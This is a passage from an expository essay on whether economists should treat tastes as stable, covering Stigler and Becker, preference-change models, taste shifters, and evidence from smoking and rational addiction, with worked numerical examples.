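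hours this month = ½ × last month's hours + (⅕ × money left over) ÷ price of an hour

Suppose a listener has £108 a month for evenings out, music costs £4 an hour, and she listened for 9 hours last month. She feels she needs half that much this month, and those 4.5 hours cost £18. She spends a fifth of the remaining £90 on another 4.5 hours, so her total stays at 9. Then the price falls to £2. Her 4.5 hours now cost £9, and a fifth of the remaining £99 buys 9.9 more, so she listens for 14.4 hours. The month after that, she feels she needs 7.2 hours and listens for about 16.6, and over the following months she approaches 18. If the price then goes back to £4, she listens for 12.6 hours in the first month rather than 9, because she has got used to more.

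Her needs change every month, and in this model that is a change in taste. But the economist can no longer adjust the explanation once the half and the fifth have been estimated from her purchases.

A follower of Stigler and Becker would say that this is their own model under different names, since past listening raises present listening and the cause could equally be called skill. Pollak largely agrees, writing that for predicting behaviour, the choice between unobserved tastes and unobserved household technology is "mere semantics". But he insists, citing a 1978 article of his, that the choice can change the verdict on whether a policy makes people better off. In the month after the cheap tickets end, the woman listens for 12.6 hours whether the cheap months left her with more skill or a new need. If they left her with more skill, she gets more out of every hour than she used to and has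 gained from them. If they left her with a new need, the 9 hours that once contented her would now feel like too few, and she may have lost by them.

Pollak also defends Richard Easterlin's theory of birth rates, which explicitly includes tastes. Easterlin thought that young couples compare what they can earn with the standard of living they grew up to expect. Americans who grew up in the Depression expected little, found good jobs and had large families, whereas their children grew up in comfort, expected more and had fewer babies. Samuelson wrote in 1976 that the theory could explain waves in births much like those of the previous forty years, and he preferred it to what he called the "sterile verbalizations" of economists such as Becker. In Easterlin's theory, tastes depend on the income of the parents' household, which researchers can look up.

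Samuel Bowles extended the point to institutions in a 1998 survey, arguing that markets, firms and schools affect what people come to value as well as what they can get, much as J. K. Galbraith had said of advertising. Bowles drew on work by the sociologist Melvin Kohn, who linked the independence parents had in their jobs to how highly they valued it in their children. If Bowles was right, an economist who judges an institution only by how well it satisfies existing tastes leaves out its effect on those tastes.

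Becker's concept of social capital covers all this, but by the time he developed it he had given up fixed tastes in the ordinary sense. Some cultural explanations would not fit even his extended theory. Pollak and Susan Watkins compared these to chemical compounds, in which what people want and what they can do combine into something new. A woman whose upbringing makes an evening out alone unthinkable may have enough money and an interest in music. An economist would have to decide whether to call her upbringing a taste or a constraint, and she might not recognise either description.

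### Arguing with oneself

People often quarrel with their own tastes. A man who smokes twenty cigarettes a day may wish that he didn't want them. Albert Hirschman's 1984 essay *Against Parsimony* follows Harry Frankfurt and Amartya Sen in treating such a wish as a metapreference, a preference about which preferences to have. Hirschman accepted that economists could ignore a whim, such as a switch from apples to pears, but he thought they should take an interest when people change their tastes after judging what they want. In his view, a taste that people argue about, with others or with themselves, has become a value, and the maxim that there is no disputing about tastes no longer applies to it.

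Economists who admire the Chicago approach sometimes concede that tastes change. AIER's *What preferences do you want?*, an opinion piece from an American free-market institute, presents fixed preferences as a modelling assumption that nobody believes is literally true. It adds that people sometimes work on "what we want to want".

Frank Knight, who supervised Stigler's doctorate, died in 1972, before the 1977 paper appeared. In *De gustibus est disputandum*, Emmett (2006) wrote a reply for him in Knight's style. The reply is Emmett's reconstruction and can't be quoted as Knight's opinion, but its title, which reverses the maxim, fits what Knight did write. If people want better wants, as Knight believed, they must have some way to tell better wants from worse ones.

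Stigler and Becker's theory can explain the smoker. In their account, he values health and relief from craving as he always did, but his years of smoking have left him with a stock that makes relief harder to get. When he wishes he didn't want cigarettes, he is regretting that stock. The theory also allows argument to change what people do by correcting their beliefs, as when a doctor tells him how much longer he would live if he stopped. It has more trouble explaining a woman who has known for years how slaughterhouses work and gives up meat after a friend convinces her that the animals' suffering matters. She has learned no new fact about the meat, and she is no worse at cooking or enjoying it. Someone could say that she has become more skilled at producing a clear conscience, but then Callahan's complaint would apply again.

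### Evidence from personality tests

Bryan Caplan disputed the other half of the thesis, that tastes don't differ importantly between people. In a 2003 article he pointed out that psychologists had spent decades measuring what Stigler and Becker treated as unmeasurable. Questionnaires score people on traits such as extraversion, openness and agreeableness. The scores differ widely between people and help predict what they do, including what work they choose. Caplan concluded that economists have evidence about tastes that doesn't come from the choices they are trying to explain.

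Adults' personality scores also tend to stay fairly steady over the years. So the tests are evidence against the claim that people have the same tastes and, if anything, support the claim that tastes last. They would help an economist explain why one neighbour goes to more parties than another, but they are little help in explaining why a woman whose personality hasn't changed now listens to twice as much music as she did last year.

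A Chicago economist could dispute that the questionnaires measure tastes. An extravert might just be better at getting enjoyment out of a party, as a trained listener gets more out of a fugue, and asking whether someone enjoys parties would not distinguish this skill from a difference in taste. This explanation is plausible for extraversion but strained for agreeableness, which includes sympathy for other people, because caring whether a stranger suffers is hard to describe as a skill for producing something else.

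### Beliefs, desires and Bradley's three models

Philosophers who study decisions usually describe a person by her beliefs and desires. In *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, Bradley (2009) used this description to test how much human behaviour fixed tastes could explain. His three models differ in how much of a person's mind can change.

Suppose a woman is choosing between a film and a concert on Friday. The film is worth 6 to her. The concert is worth 10 if a pianist she admires plays and 2 if a substitute does, and she thinks there is a 40% chance that the pianist will play. The concert's expected value is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2, or 5.2, so she prefers the film.

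In the classical conditioning model, a person changes her preferences only when she receives new information. For example, when the hall confirms that the pianist will play, the value of the concert rises to 10 and she switches to it. Her tastes and the way she interprets evidence stay the same. The model covers many ordinary changes of mind and fits the stable-tastes assumption exactly. But it requires her to become certain of some definite fact, which she can never doubt afterward.

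The Jeffrey conditioning model, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, lets her prior beliefs change too. She might glimpse a poster from a bus and become 70% confident that the pianist is playing, without being able to name anything she has learned for certain. The concert is now worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2, or 7.6, so she switches. Her confidence can also fall again. Her basic desires stay fixed, so the model cannot explain why a woman who is as sure as ever about Friday's programme no longer wants to go.

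Generalised conditioning lets the basic desires change as well. If she loses interest in brilliant piano playing, the value of a concert by this pianist may drop from 10 to 5, and she will choose the film even when she is sure that he will appear. Her other preferences must then change to match. Each option's new value is the average of the new values of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely she now thinks each outcome is, so a recital next month and the pianist's recordings lose value too.

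This last model can represent all the cases that defeat the other two, but it doesn't explain why she lost interest. Stigler and Becker would see that as the freedom they had complained about. Bradley answers that economists who insist on fixed tastes must make assumptions about people's beliefs instead, and that these may be just as ad hoc and no better constrained by evidence. I think this is a fair objection to someone who invents a new belief for every case. It doesn't apply to the babysitter's fee. Bradley also had another motive for letting desires change. *The kinematics of belief and desire* (Bradley, 2007) treats a change in preference as a matter of judgement, of making up one's mind, whereas classical decision theory treats it as the automatic result of adding information to fixed desires.

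In *Preference change and conservatism*, Grüne-Yanoff criticises Bradley's approach as unrealistic and argues that it neglects both the similarity between new and old preferences and the gaps in people's rankings. To see why similarity matters, suppose that a woman ranks a concert above a film and a film above a dinner, and then comes to prefer the dinner to the concert. To stay consistent, she has to change something else. She could move the dinner to the top, move the concert to the bottom, or reverse the whole list. The first two options each change two of the three comparisons, while the third changes all of them, so a person who changes her mind as little as possible would avoid the third. She would still need a reason to choose between the first two, such as having been less sure about the dinner all along. And if she had never formed a view on dinners, she would have no old ranking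 of them to revise.

### When a feature starts to matter

Some changes in preference seem too deep to be explained by new information. Dietrich and List (2011), in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, mention a businessman who survives a plane crash and devotes his life to charity, and a racist who gives up his racism after making friends with a new neighbour of another race. In their model, the things people choose between have several dimensions. A wine, for example, can be sweet or dry, cheap or expensive, oaky or not. Only some dimensions motivate a given person at a given time, and these are called motivationally salient. Preferences change when a dimension becomes salient or stops being salient.

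They impose two conditions. A person is indifferent between options that match on every salient dimension, and making further dimensions salient can't always reverse a preference between two options unless the options differ on one of them. If at least three dimensions are capable of mattering to the person, it follows that the value of an option x is a simple sum:

u_S(x) = Σ v_j(x_j), added up over every dimension j in S

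S is the set of salient dimensions, x_j is where the option lies on dimension j, and v_j is the value the person gives to that position. Take a drinker who values two wines like this:

| Dimension | House white | Aged white |
|---|---|---|
| Sweetness | 3 | 2 |
| Price | 4 | 1 |
| Oak | 0 | 6 |

If he cares only about sweetness and price, the house white scores 7 and the aged white 3. Once he also cares about oak, the house white still scores 7 but the aged white scores 9, so he changes his order even though the numbers in the table are the same.

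Dietrich and List deny that the wine drinker has learned anything. He may have known all along which wine was oaky and not been moved by it. They also point out that features can lose their salience. A poor man who grows rich may stop caring about the features of goods that matter to the poor, though he remembers everything he knew about poverty. This is hard to describe as learning, since he has gained no information that would explain the change. An economist could still treat every such change as a change in information by adding enough detail to the options and to the person's beliefs about them. Dietrich and List think this would make the picture of the mind unnaturally complicated, and that keeping basic preferences fixed is not worth the added complexity.

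The model is stricter than it may look. Ten dimensions allow 1,024 sets of salient ones, and without the two conditions an economist might need a separate value function for each set. The conditions reduce this to ten functions of one variable each, so a researcher who had worked out the drinker's values could predict his ranking whichever dimensions were salient.

Whether the conditions can be tested depends largely on whether anyone can tell which dimensions are salient without looking at the choices. Dietrich and List allow two interpretations. On the first, salience is a psychological fact about how someone perceives or imagines the options, and experiments could refute the conditions. On the second, the conditions are part of what it means to identify the dimensions correctly, so a theorist who finds an exception redraws the dimensions until it disappears. This second interpretation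 is no easier to refute than Stigler and Becker's theory.

Their example of cars shows the danger. They wrote when large cars were going out of fashion, and suggested that energy efficiency had become salient to buyers who had always known that such cars burned a lot of fuel. Petrol had also become more expensive, and they presumed, without giving figures, that this didn't account for the whole change. Large cars have since come back into fashion, and someone using the model could explain that just as easily by saying that efficiency had stopped being salient. Their political example has more evidence behind it. Political scientists had found that class and income were strong predictors of how Americans voted in 1960, and that by 2000 race had become the dominant division between the parties. A politician can try to win votes by drawing attention to a different dimension, without changing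 anyone's position on the old one.

Dietrich and List also keep the values v_j fixed whichever dimensions are salient, so a drinker who gives oak a negative value can start or stop caring about it but can never come to love it. Their connoisseur is also open to question as an example of changing tastes, because learning to pick out oak and acidity takes practice. Stigler and Becker would call the resulting skill consumption capital, and they would have a good case for a novice who can't yet taste the difference.

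### Choosing what to value

B. Douglas Bernheim and three co-authors went further in 2021 and let people choose their own preferences. In their theory, a person evaluates her life through a worldview, which may be a mixture of several pure ones, and in each period she picks the worldview she will hold in the next. She can't bind her later selves. Her current outlook still carries weight, because she judges each future experience partly as she will see it then and partly as she sees it now:

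value of a future experience = (1 − λ) × its value to her then + λ × its value to her now

A person with a high λ has little of what the theory calls mindset flexibility. Bernheim and his co-authors conjectured that such people would end up with a pure worldview. Liu (2026) disproved the conjecture with a small example in *Persistent Mixed Worldviews in the Theory of Chosen Preferences*. The example can be illustrated by a woman torn equally between living for music and living for her career. She can leave her job to play full-time, work every evening for promotion, or keep her present hours and play at weekends. She would value these options at 1, −3 and 0 if she had a purely musical outlook, and at −3, 1 and 0 if she had a purely careerist one. With both outlooks in equal parts, she values either extreme at −1 and the compromise at 0, so she keeps her present hours and plays at weekends.

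She could become a pure musician without penalty, and would then happily leave her job. That life would be worth 1 to the person she would become and −1 to the person she is now. Weighting these values by 1 − λ and λ gives 1 − 2λ. If λ is 0.3, the result is 0.4, which is more than the 0 she gets from the compromise, so she converts immediately. If λ is 0.7, the result is −0.4, and she stays divided permanently, provided she correctly foresees what her later selves will do. Liu found the same pattern for any number of worldviews.

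The example depends on an exact tie, since both worldviews value weekend playing at 0. Liu showed that if every life a person might choose has one pure worldview that values it more than any other does, the person ends up with a pure worldview in any stable pattern of choices (a stationary equilibrium). Exact ties must be rare, but near ties may be common. When the values are very close, the person is likely to keep the compromise for a long time before converting, and an observer could watch for years without seeing any sign of the change.

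The theory requires comparing how good life is under different worldviews. Adding 5 to the value a musician assigns to every outcome would not change any choice a settled musician makes, but it would make becoming a musician far more attractive. Liu accepts that such comparisons are a substantive assumption. No choice made within a single worldview could reveal them, so the theory relies on something at least as hard to observe as consumption capital.

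A defender of stable tastes might also point out that the values within each pure worldview and the weight on the present self never change. Becker himself had already moved partway in this direction in 1997, twenty years after ruling out time preference, when he and Casey Mulligan published a model of people who put effort into caring more about their own future.

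## The view that the choice is a convention

On the convention view, we cannot tell from people's choices whether their tastes or their circumstances changed, just as a surveyor cannot determine by measurement whether to count heights from sea level or from the town square. Defenders and critics of stable tastes, however, mostly agree that they are arguing about a fact.

Jacobs comes close to this view when he calls stability "a matter of definition". He was answering Becker and Robert Michael, who argued in 1973 that no social science had a well-developed theory of how preferences form, so an economist who let preferences change could explain any observation and learn nothing from it. Jacobs thinks useful theories of preference formation now exist. He also points out that the charge of arbitrariness applies just as well to models with fixed tastes, as his example of ice cream and winter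 boots showed. If so, arbitrariness gives no reason to prefer either kind of model.

### Two models of the same 18 hours

The example of the woman who went from 9 hours of music to 18 shows how complete the tie can be. In this version an hour costs £1, to keep the sums simple. Her hours of music are x, and the pounds she spends on everything else are z.

In model A her taste is fixed:

utility = 6√(gx) + z

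Here g is the amount of appreciation she gets from an hour. It rises from 1 to 2, perhaps because she took a class, or because advertising convinced her that concerts have more to offer. In model B she gets no better at listening but comes to care more:

utility = k√x + z

Here k rises from 6 to 6√2, or about 8.49. In both models she buys hours until one more is worth its price, p. In model A another hour is worth 3√g/√x, so she buys 9g/p² hours. In model B it is worth k/(2√x), so she buys k²/(4p²) hours. Both formulas give 9/p² before the change and 18/p² after it.

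| Price of an hour | Hours before (both models) | Hours after, model A | Hours after, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1 | 9 | 18 | 18 |
| £1.50 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| £2 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| £3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

An economist could run an experiment with every ticket price from a penny upwards and never find a difference, because 6√(2x) and 6√2 × √x are the same number. The models differ only about things that she doesn't buy. In model A she now produces 36 units of appreciation at 50p each, whereas model B has no such units. (They can also lead to different verdicts on whether she is better off.)

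The tie depends on how the economist writes the change in taste. In model B, caring more multiplies the value of every hour. If caring more instead added the same number of pence to the value of every hour, the models could still agree at £1 but would disagree at other prices.

### Rewriting a taste as a price

Adams, Blundell and colleagues (2015), in *Prices versus preferences*, used this additive form to prove a more general equivalence, which doesn't depend on square roots. They begin with a base utility v(q), where q lists the quantities of all the goods a person buys. They then add a taste shifter α for each good, which can be positive or negative and can differ from one period to the next:

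u(q) = v(q) + α₁q₁ + α₂q₂ + …

The person buys each good until the utility of one more unit equals its price multiplied by λ, the utility of an extra pound. For good 1 this means

(utility of one more unit under v) + α₁ = λp₁

Moving the taste shifter to the other side gives

utility of one more unit under v = λ(p₁ − α₁/λ)

This is also the condition for someone who has utility v, with no taste shifter, and faces a price of p₁ − α₁/λ, which Adams and colleagues call the virtual price. If this second person has just enough money to buy the same basket at virtual prices, she will choose it. Adams and colleagues call α₁/λ the taste wedge. It is the change in what the person with the taste shifter would pay for one more unit.

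In the music example, λ is 1. Under last year's taste, an eighteenth hour would be worth about 71p, but the woman pays £1 for it, so the taste shifter is about 29p. If she has £100, she spends £18 on music and £82 on other things. A woman with last year's taste would buy the same basket if music cost 71p an hour and she had £94.73. The 71p is the virtual price of an hour, which is different from the 50p in model A, the shadow price of a unit of appreciation.

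The equivalence holds for one observation at a time. If the price rose to £2 and the shifter stayed at 29p, the economist would predict that the woman buys about 3.1 hours, whereas models A and B both predict 4.5. To match them, the economist would have to raise the shifter to 59p, even though the woman's taste changed only once in model B.

### Why one changeable taste is enough

A model that lets every taste shift in every period has as many free parameters as observations, so its fit is unsurprising. But Adams and colleagues also proved, in their Theorem 2, that shifts in the taste for a single good are nearly always enough. These shifts can explain any finite record of prices and purchases, as long as the person buys a different quantity of that good in each period.

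Suppose that in March a film costs £20 and a dinner £10, and a woman buys two films and one dinner for £50. In May the prices are swapped, and she buys one film and two dinners, again for £50. Each month, the other month's films and dinners would have cost her £40. She also listens to two hours of music in March and one in May, at £5 an hour. With music included, her March basket costs £60, when the May basket would have cost £45, and her May basket costs £55, when the March basket would have cost £50. No fixed taste fits these choices, because each month she turns down the other month's basket even though it would have cost less.

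Now suppose she cared less about music in May, by £10 an hour, so that her virtual price for music that month is £15. At that price the May basket costs £65 and the March basket £70, so she behaves in May like someone with unchanged tastes who could no longer afford the March basket, and the contradiction disappears. Any virtual price above £10 would remove it, because the March basket has one more hour of music than the May basket but £10 less spending on films and dinners.

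The general proof works the same way. For each period, the economist picks a virtual price so high that the person couldn't afford any basket with more music. She then behaves as if she ranked baskets by how much music they contain, and a ranking by quantity is always consistent. If she had listened for the same number of hours in both months, a higher virtual price would have added the same amount to the cost of both baskets, and the contradiction would have remained. The theorem therefore requires the quantities to differ. This requirement most often fails when a person buys none of the good in several periods.

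Adams and colleagues adapted this proof from Varian's *Revealed Preference with a Subset of Goods* (1988). Varian showed that if the price of one good is missing from the records and the quantities of that good are all different, a researcher can conclude nothing about the consumer, because suitable missing prices can reconcile any choices with a fixed utility function. A taste shifter has the same effect as a missing price, because the economist knows what the shop charged but not the virtual price. *Consumer Behaviour and Revealed Preference* (Blundell, 2017) therefore describes the search for taste shifters as a "missing price problem".

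Varian stated that choices are also unrestricted if the prices of a good are known but the quantities are not. *A Comment on Revealed Preference with a Subset of Goods* (van Bruggen, 2016) gives a counterexample to his proof, but also a new proof of the theorem. An economist studying home listening may be in this position if she knows a person's wage but not how many hours he spends listening to his records.

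These results support Jacobs's point about arbitrariness. If one changeable taste can fit almost any record of purchases, so can fixed tastes with one hidden price, and Stigler and Becker's shadow prices are hidden. Explanations that use fixed tastes therefore have the same "endless degrees of freedom" that Stigler and Becker complained about in explanations that use changing tastes.

### The smallest change that fits

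Since many patterns of taste change fit the same record, Adams and colleagues need a rule for choosing one. They fix the tastes of one reference period and then look for the taste shifters that fit the data with the smallest sum of squares:

minimise α₁² + α₂² + … + α_T²

Here the subscripts stand for periods, and all the shifters belong to the same good. This is also a tie-breaking convention, and it competes with Stigler and Becker's. Stigler and Becker set the change in taste to zero and attribute the rest to unrecorded prices and skills. Adams and colleagues treat the recorded prices as accurate and count as taste whatever those prices and the person's budget can't explain.

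The rule picks the smallest taste change that fits, which for the woman's 9 and 18 hours is surprisingly zero if music costs £1 and she has £100 in both years. Each basket then costs £100 in either year, so she may have been indifferent between them.

A change in price makes her choices more informative. Suppose that music rises to £1.20 an hour in the second year and her budget rises to £101.80, just enough to buy last year's 9 hours and £91 of other things. With a fixed taste she would not buy more music, but models A and B both predict that she will buy 12.5 hours. The smallest shift in taste that accounts for this is 20p an hour, which exactly cancels the price rise. In model B, the shift is actually 35p, because with her old taste another hour would be worth only 85p to her at that point. The rule gives the smallest possible change in her taste, and the true change may be much larger.

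In the lecture, Blundell describes a procedure that lies between the two conventions. The economist first tries to explain the data with stable tastes and allows a change in taste only if that fails. Stable tastes are the default, as they are for Stigler and Becker, but the economist can reject them on the evidence of the recorded prices.

### British smokers from 1980 to 2000

Adams and colleagues applied their rule to tobacco in the United Kingdom, where tobacco prices rose a good deal relative to those of other everyday goods between 1980 and 2000. They asked whether the price rise could explain the fall in smoking without any change in taste.

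Their data came from the Family Expenditure Survey, which records the spending of about 7,000 households a year. They used every second year, partly to weaken the effect of habit. The survey questions different households each time, so they followed a generation, people aged 25 to 35 in 1980. They divided it into those who had left school by 15, then the legal minimum, and those who had stayed on. Within each group they ranked people by the share of their spending that went on tobacco and compared those at the 55th, 65th and 75th percentiles, whom they called light, moderate and heavy smokers. The comparison assumes that price rises and changes in taste never reorder people within a group, an assumption they call "strong but not incredible".

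They then estimated what each kind of smoker would buy with just enough money to afford the group's typical basket from two years earlier, as in the example with the £1.20 ticket. The shares of spending that went on tobacco were:

| | Left school by 15, 1980 | Left school by 15, 2000 | Stayed on, 1980 | Stayed on, 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light smokers | 6.7% | 3.0% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Moderate smokers | 8.3% | 6.7% | 3.6% | 0.6% |
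| Heavy smokers | 10.7% | 9.4% | 7.1% | 2.5% |

The rise in price could not explain the fall in smoking in any of the six groups. Explaining it required some shift in taste away from tobacco in every group, and the shift was larger among the better educated. The difference between the education groups was statistically significant for light and moderate smokers but not for heavy smokers. In several years, the less educated heavy smokers showed no significant shift from the 1980 starting point. Adams and colleagues suggest that heavy smokers' taste for tobacco is more robust, and mention evidence that nicotine addiction is partly genetic.

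They also concluded that education is largely irrelevant to how heavy smokers' tastes changed, which goes further than the evidence. The table shows a large fall for heavy smokers who had stayed on at school and a small one for those who had not. This difference is not statistically significant, but in a survey of this size it may still be real. When they separated light drinkers from heavy drinkers, the difference between education groups was significant only for moderate smokers who drank little. People who both smoked and drank heavily hardly changed what they would pay for tobacco, whatever their education.

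### Did tastes change, or beliefs?

Over the same period, people learned that smoking is bad for the heart. Adams and colleagues report that 25.8% of people surveyed in 1984 believed that smoking causes heart disease, and 80.6% in 1996. They also report that belief rose from 45.2% to 83.3% among the more educated and from 39.8% to 72.4% among the less educated. The 1984 figures can't all describe the same sample, since the overall figure is lower than the figure for either group. But all of them show a large rise, and the gap between the education groups roughly doubled, from 5.4 to 10.9 percentage points.

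If these beliefs explain the fall in smoking, the "taste change" in the study was a change in belief, not in taste in the sense used here. Suppose a smoker thinks there is a 30% chance that cigarettes damage the heart, and would count that damage as a loss of £2 a packet. The expected damage is 60p a packet. When he becomes 80% sure, it rises to £1.60, so he will pay £1 less for a packet. He still enjoys smoking and cares about his heart as much as before, but an economist who had only his receipts would estimate a taste shifter of minus £1. Bradley would class this as a change in preference due to information, with the smoker's basic desires unchanged.

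Adams and colleagues recognise that their taste shifters can include information. They describe a campaign against smoking as a "taste-tax", because it raises the virtual price of tobacco just as a tax raises the real price. They say the figures on belief suggest a link between learning and taste change, but leave a formal test to later work. Stigler and Becker could therefore accept nearly everything in the study and say that it measures what smokers learned.

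The heavy smokers are harder to explain this way. They presumably saw the same warnings, but the less educated among them changed little. Perhaps fewer of them believed the warnings, but the survey figures don't separate heavy smokers from lighter ones. They may also have believed the warnings but been too dependent on nicotine to act on them. Information is not the only possible cause among the lighter smokers either, since some may have come to dislike smoking as their friends gave it up. Receipts can't distinguish between these explanations, because each would produce the same purchases.

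### Is it an assertion about the world?

Stigler and Becker described their thesis as "an assertion about the world", which is hard to reconcile with the convention reading. In their discussion of advertising, they also wrote that "more than a simple change in language is involved", and they supported this with predictions.

In their model of advertising, a household gets gx units of a commodity, such as prestige, from x units of a firm's product. Advertising raises g by making buyers believe, rightly or wrongly, that they get more from each unit. If a unit of prestige is worth π, the firm can charge π × g for its product. Suppose that π and g both start at 1 and that advertising doubles g while the firm's output stays the same. Buyers now get twice as much prestige from the firm, and what happens to π depends on the elasticity of their demand for it:

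| Elasticity of demand for the commodity | Value of a unit, π | Price the firm can charge |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite (perfect competition) | £1 | £2 |
| 2 | 71p | £1.41 |
| 1 | 50p | £1 |
| 0.5 | 25p | 50p |

In Stigler and Becker's account, advertising is most profitable where competition is strongest. They contrasted this with the conventional theory, in which a firm in a perfectly competitive market has no reason to advertise, because buyers already know that its product is the same as everyone else's. A jeweller who is the only maker of a certain brooch might still compete with furs, large cars and elaborate parties, because they also provide prestige.

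This prediction could turn out false, but it doesn't come from the assumption that tastes are stable. A critic could write down the same formula, call g the strength of the buyer's taste for the brooch, and say that advertising doubles it, without changing the table. The prediction depends on three assumptions about advertising: that it multiplies the value of each unit, leaves rival firms' products as valuable as before, and is no less effective where demand is more elastic. Stigler and Becker admitted in a footnote that the result might not hold without the last assumption.

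The claim is therefore partly right. Stigler and Becker's theory of advertising is a claim about the world, but if purchases are the only evidence, whether to describe g as a skill, a belief or a taste is a matter of convention. At the end of the paper, Stigler and Becker called their hypothesis "trivial" because it was merely the assertion that economists should apply their standard logic as widely as possible, which sounds more like advice than a claim about people.

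### Restrictions that choices can test

Both sides can restrict their explanations so that purchases could refute them. One way is to limit the size of the hidden change. In the example of the films and dinners, the woman's virtual price for music in May had to be above £10, more than £5 above the real price. An economist with good reason to think her taste could not have shifted that much would have to reject the explanation. Varian proved a similar result for missing prices by limiting how much the person could have spent on the missing good. He suggested using the smallest limit that fits the data as an index of how much differences in taste would have to matter.

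Another restriction is separability, which means that the woman's ranking of films and dinners doesn't depend on how much music she hears. Her choices of films and dinners must then be consistent by themselves, whatever happens to her taste for music. They are inconsistent, because each month she spent £50 on one combination when the one she chose in the other month would have cost £40. An economist can also require tastes to move in only one direction, which Blundell mentions as an option for tobacco. A model in which people's taste for smoking only weakens would fail if they smoked much more in some later year with nothing else to explain the increase.

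Data on many people can help test a model even if everyone's tastes change all the time. Kashaev and Aguiar's *Nonparametric Analysis of Dynamic Random Utility Models* (2022) allows each person to have a new utility function in every period, whether or not it is related to the old one. One person's purchases over time therefore can't refute the model. But suppose that in a single month a researcher gives £50 each to a large number of people and randomly assigns half of them to the March prices and half to the May prices. If 60% of the first half buy two films and one dinner, and 60% of the second half buy one film and two dinners, the results conflict with the model. Each of these buyers could have had the other combination for £40, so nobody with a single consistent ranking would make the first choice at March prices and the second at May prices. The two shares can therefore add up to at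 most 100%, but here they add up to 120%.

Records that follow the same people over time restrict the model further, because choices can pass this test in each month separately and still fail when the months are combined. In a later application, Kashaev, Aguiar and colleagues found in *Dynamic and Stochastic Rational Behavior* (2023) that changing utility functions could explain a population's choices but fixed ones could not.

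The test works only if the spread of tastes is the same whatever prices people face. Random assignment ensures this in an experiment, but it may not be true of tobacco taxes. A government that raises such a tax usually has to argue publicly that smoking is harmful, so people's beliefs or tastes may change along with the price. *Price Isn't Everything*, a study of taxes on harmful goods, presents evidence that these other influences are easily mistaken for effects of price, and that accounting for them substantially reduces the estimated response to the tax itself.

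## What evidence can separate changed tastes from changed circumstances

A change in taste and a change in skill can often explain the same prices and purchases. Economists have therefore looked for other facts about the buyer, such as what she expected to pay later, where she used to live, what she believed about the product and whether she had tried it.

### Prices that people expect

In *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988), Becker and Murphy applied the idea of consumption capital to a smoker who has fixed tastes and plans ahead. Smoking adds to his stock, and part of it fades:

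change in stock = smoking now − δ × stock

Suppose he smokes 20 packs a month and a quarter of the stock fades each month (δ = 0.25). His stock settles at 80, where the 20 packs he adds replace the 20 units that fade. If he smokes only 10 packs this month, he starts the next with a stock of 70.

A larger stock of past smoking makes the smoker worse off overall but makes another cigarette worth more to him. If he knows that a tax will make him cut down next month, he does better to start that month with a smaller stock, so he cuts down now. Someone who gave no thought to the future would carry on as before until the price went up. Becker and Murphy therefore proposed responses to expected prices as a major way to tell a far-sighted addict from a short-sighted one.

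The model doesn't imply that everyone who tries cigarettes gets hooked. Smoking more today leads to smoking more later only if

(σ + 2δ) × a > b

In this model, a person can form a smoking habit only if (σ + 2δ)a > b. Here σ is the rate at which the person discounts the future, δ is the rate at which the stock of past smoking wears off, a is how much another unit of that stock raises the value of a cigarette, and b is how quickly the harm from each further unit of stock grows. Suppose a is 3, b is 2 and δ is 0.2 a year. For a man who discounts the future at 10% a year, the left side is 1.5, which is less than 2, so he won't form a habit. At 30% a year it is 2.1, so he can.

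This partly answers Callahan's question of why only some people who try heroin become addicted, but it relies on a difference in time preference, which Stigler and Becker had ruled out. Becker and Murphy suggested a way to avoid this. Someone with ten years to live behaves roughly as if he discounted the future at 10% a year, even if he has no time preference, because he has little future to consider. They also let events add to the stock directly. A soldier who took heroin under the stress of fighting in Vietnam might come home with a large enough stock to stay addicted, while his twin who never went would have given it up.

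### Cigarettes and milk

Becker, Michael Grossman and Murphy tested the theory on cigarette sales in American states from 1955 to 1985, in work they published in 1994. They related each year's smoking to that year's price and to smoking in the years before and after:

smoking this year = k + m × smoking last year + n × smoking next year − q × price this year

If m, the effect of past smoking on current smoking, is positive, smoking builds a habit. If n, the link between future and current smoking, is positive too, smokers seem to be planning ahead. The same influences may affect smoking in neighbouring years, so the economists used past and future prices to isolate the part of the relationship that came from price. Both m and n were positive. Frank Chaloupka's *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking* (1990) supported the model with data on individual adults from a national health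 survey, though younger and less educated smokers behaved more short-sightedly.

Auld and Grootendorst (2004), in *An empirical analysis of milk addiction*, ran the same kind of test on Canadian national data and found that milk, eggs and oranges also looked rationally addictive, and that milk looked more addictive than cigarettes. The test can mislead because national consumption changes slowly. If Canadians drink 100 litres of milk each in one year, 98 in the next and 96 in the year after, the middle figure is exactly the average of the other two. The equation will then fit well with m and n both equal to a half, even though nobody drinks less milk this year to crave it less next year. Auld and Grootendorst simulated people who never looked ahead and showed that the test often classified them as rational addicts when their consumption changed slowly.

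Defenders of the model blame the equation used to test it. *Resolving the milk addiction paradox* (Dragone and Raggi, 2021) reanalyzes the same Canadian data, replacing next year's consumption with next year's price. Future prices then had a clear effect on smoking but no effect distinguishable from zero on milk, eggs or oranges. This answers the objection that the theory fits everything. The evidence for cigarettes is still weak, though, because it comes from one national figure a year. If Canadians were turning against smoking and their government responded by raising the tax, falling consumption would precede higher prices even if no smoker looked ahead.

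Gruber and Koszegi (2000), in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, had already made this objection to the American studies. They also doubted that smokers could know next year's price. Of 160 changes in state cigarette taxes between 1973 and 1996, states had enacted only 8 a full year ahead. When Gruber and Koszegi repeated the 1994 test with data up to 1997, they got similar results. But once they allowed smoking to follow a separate trend in each state, they no longer found evidence that future prices mattered.

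Gruber and Koszegi then designed a better test. In 68 cases, at least a month had passed between the vote for a tax rise and the day it took effect, so smokers could know about the rise before they had to pay it. Sales figures couldn't show how much people smoked in that period, because people hoarded cigarettes. When California announced in November 1988 that its tax would rise from 10 to 35 cents in January, sales jumped from 6.68 packs a head in November to 8.71 in December. Gruber and Koszegi instead used birth certificates, which since 1989 had recorded how much the mother smoked, for roughly 4 million births a year. They found that new mothers smoked less after a state announced a tax rise, even before the price changed, and that an announced tax had about as much effect as one already in force.

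Publicity could also explain this, since a legislative debate over a tobacco tax may remind people that smoking is harmful. Gruber and Koszegi searched Boston newspapers around two tax rises in Massachusetts and found no extra anti-smoking advertising. Nationally, the size of the coming tax mattered, but the announcement alone did not. They conceded that a larger tax might come with heavier campaigning. This is still much better evidence of foresight than the annual figures.

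### What foresight leaves open

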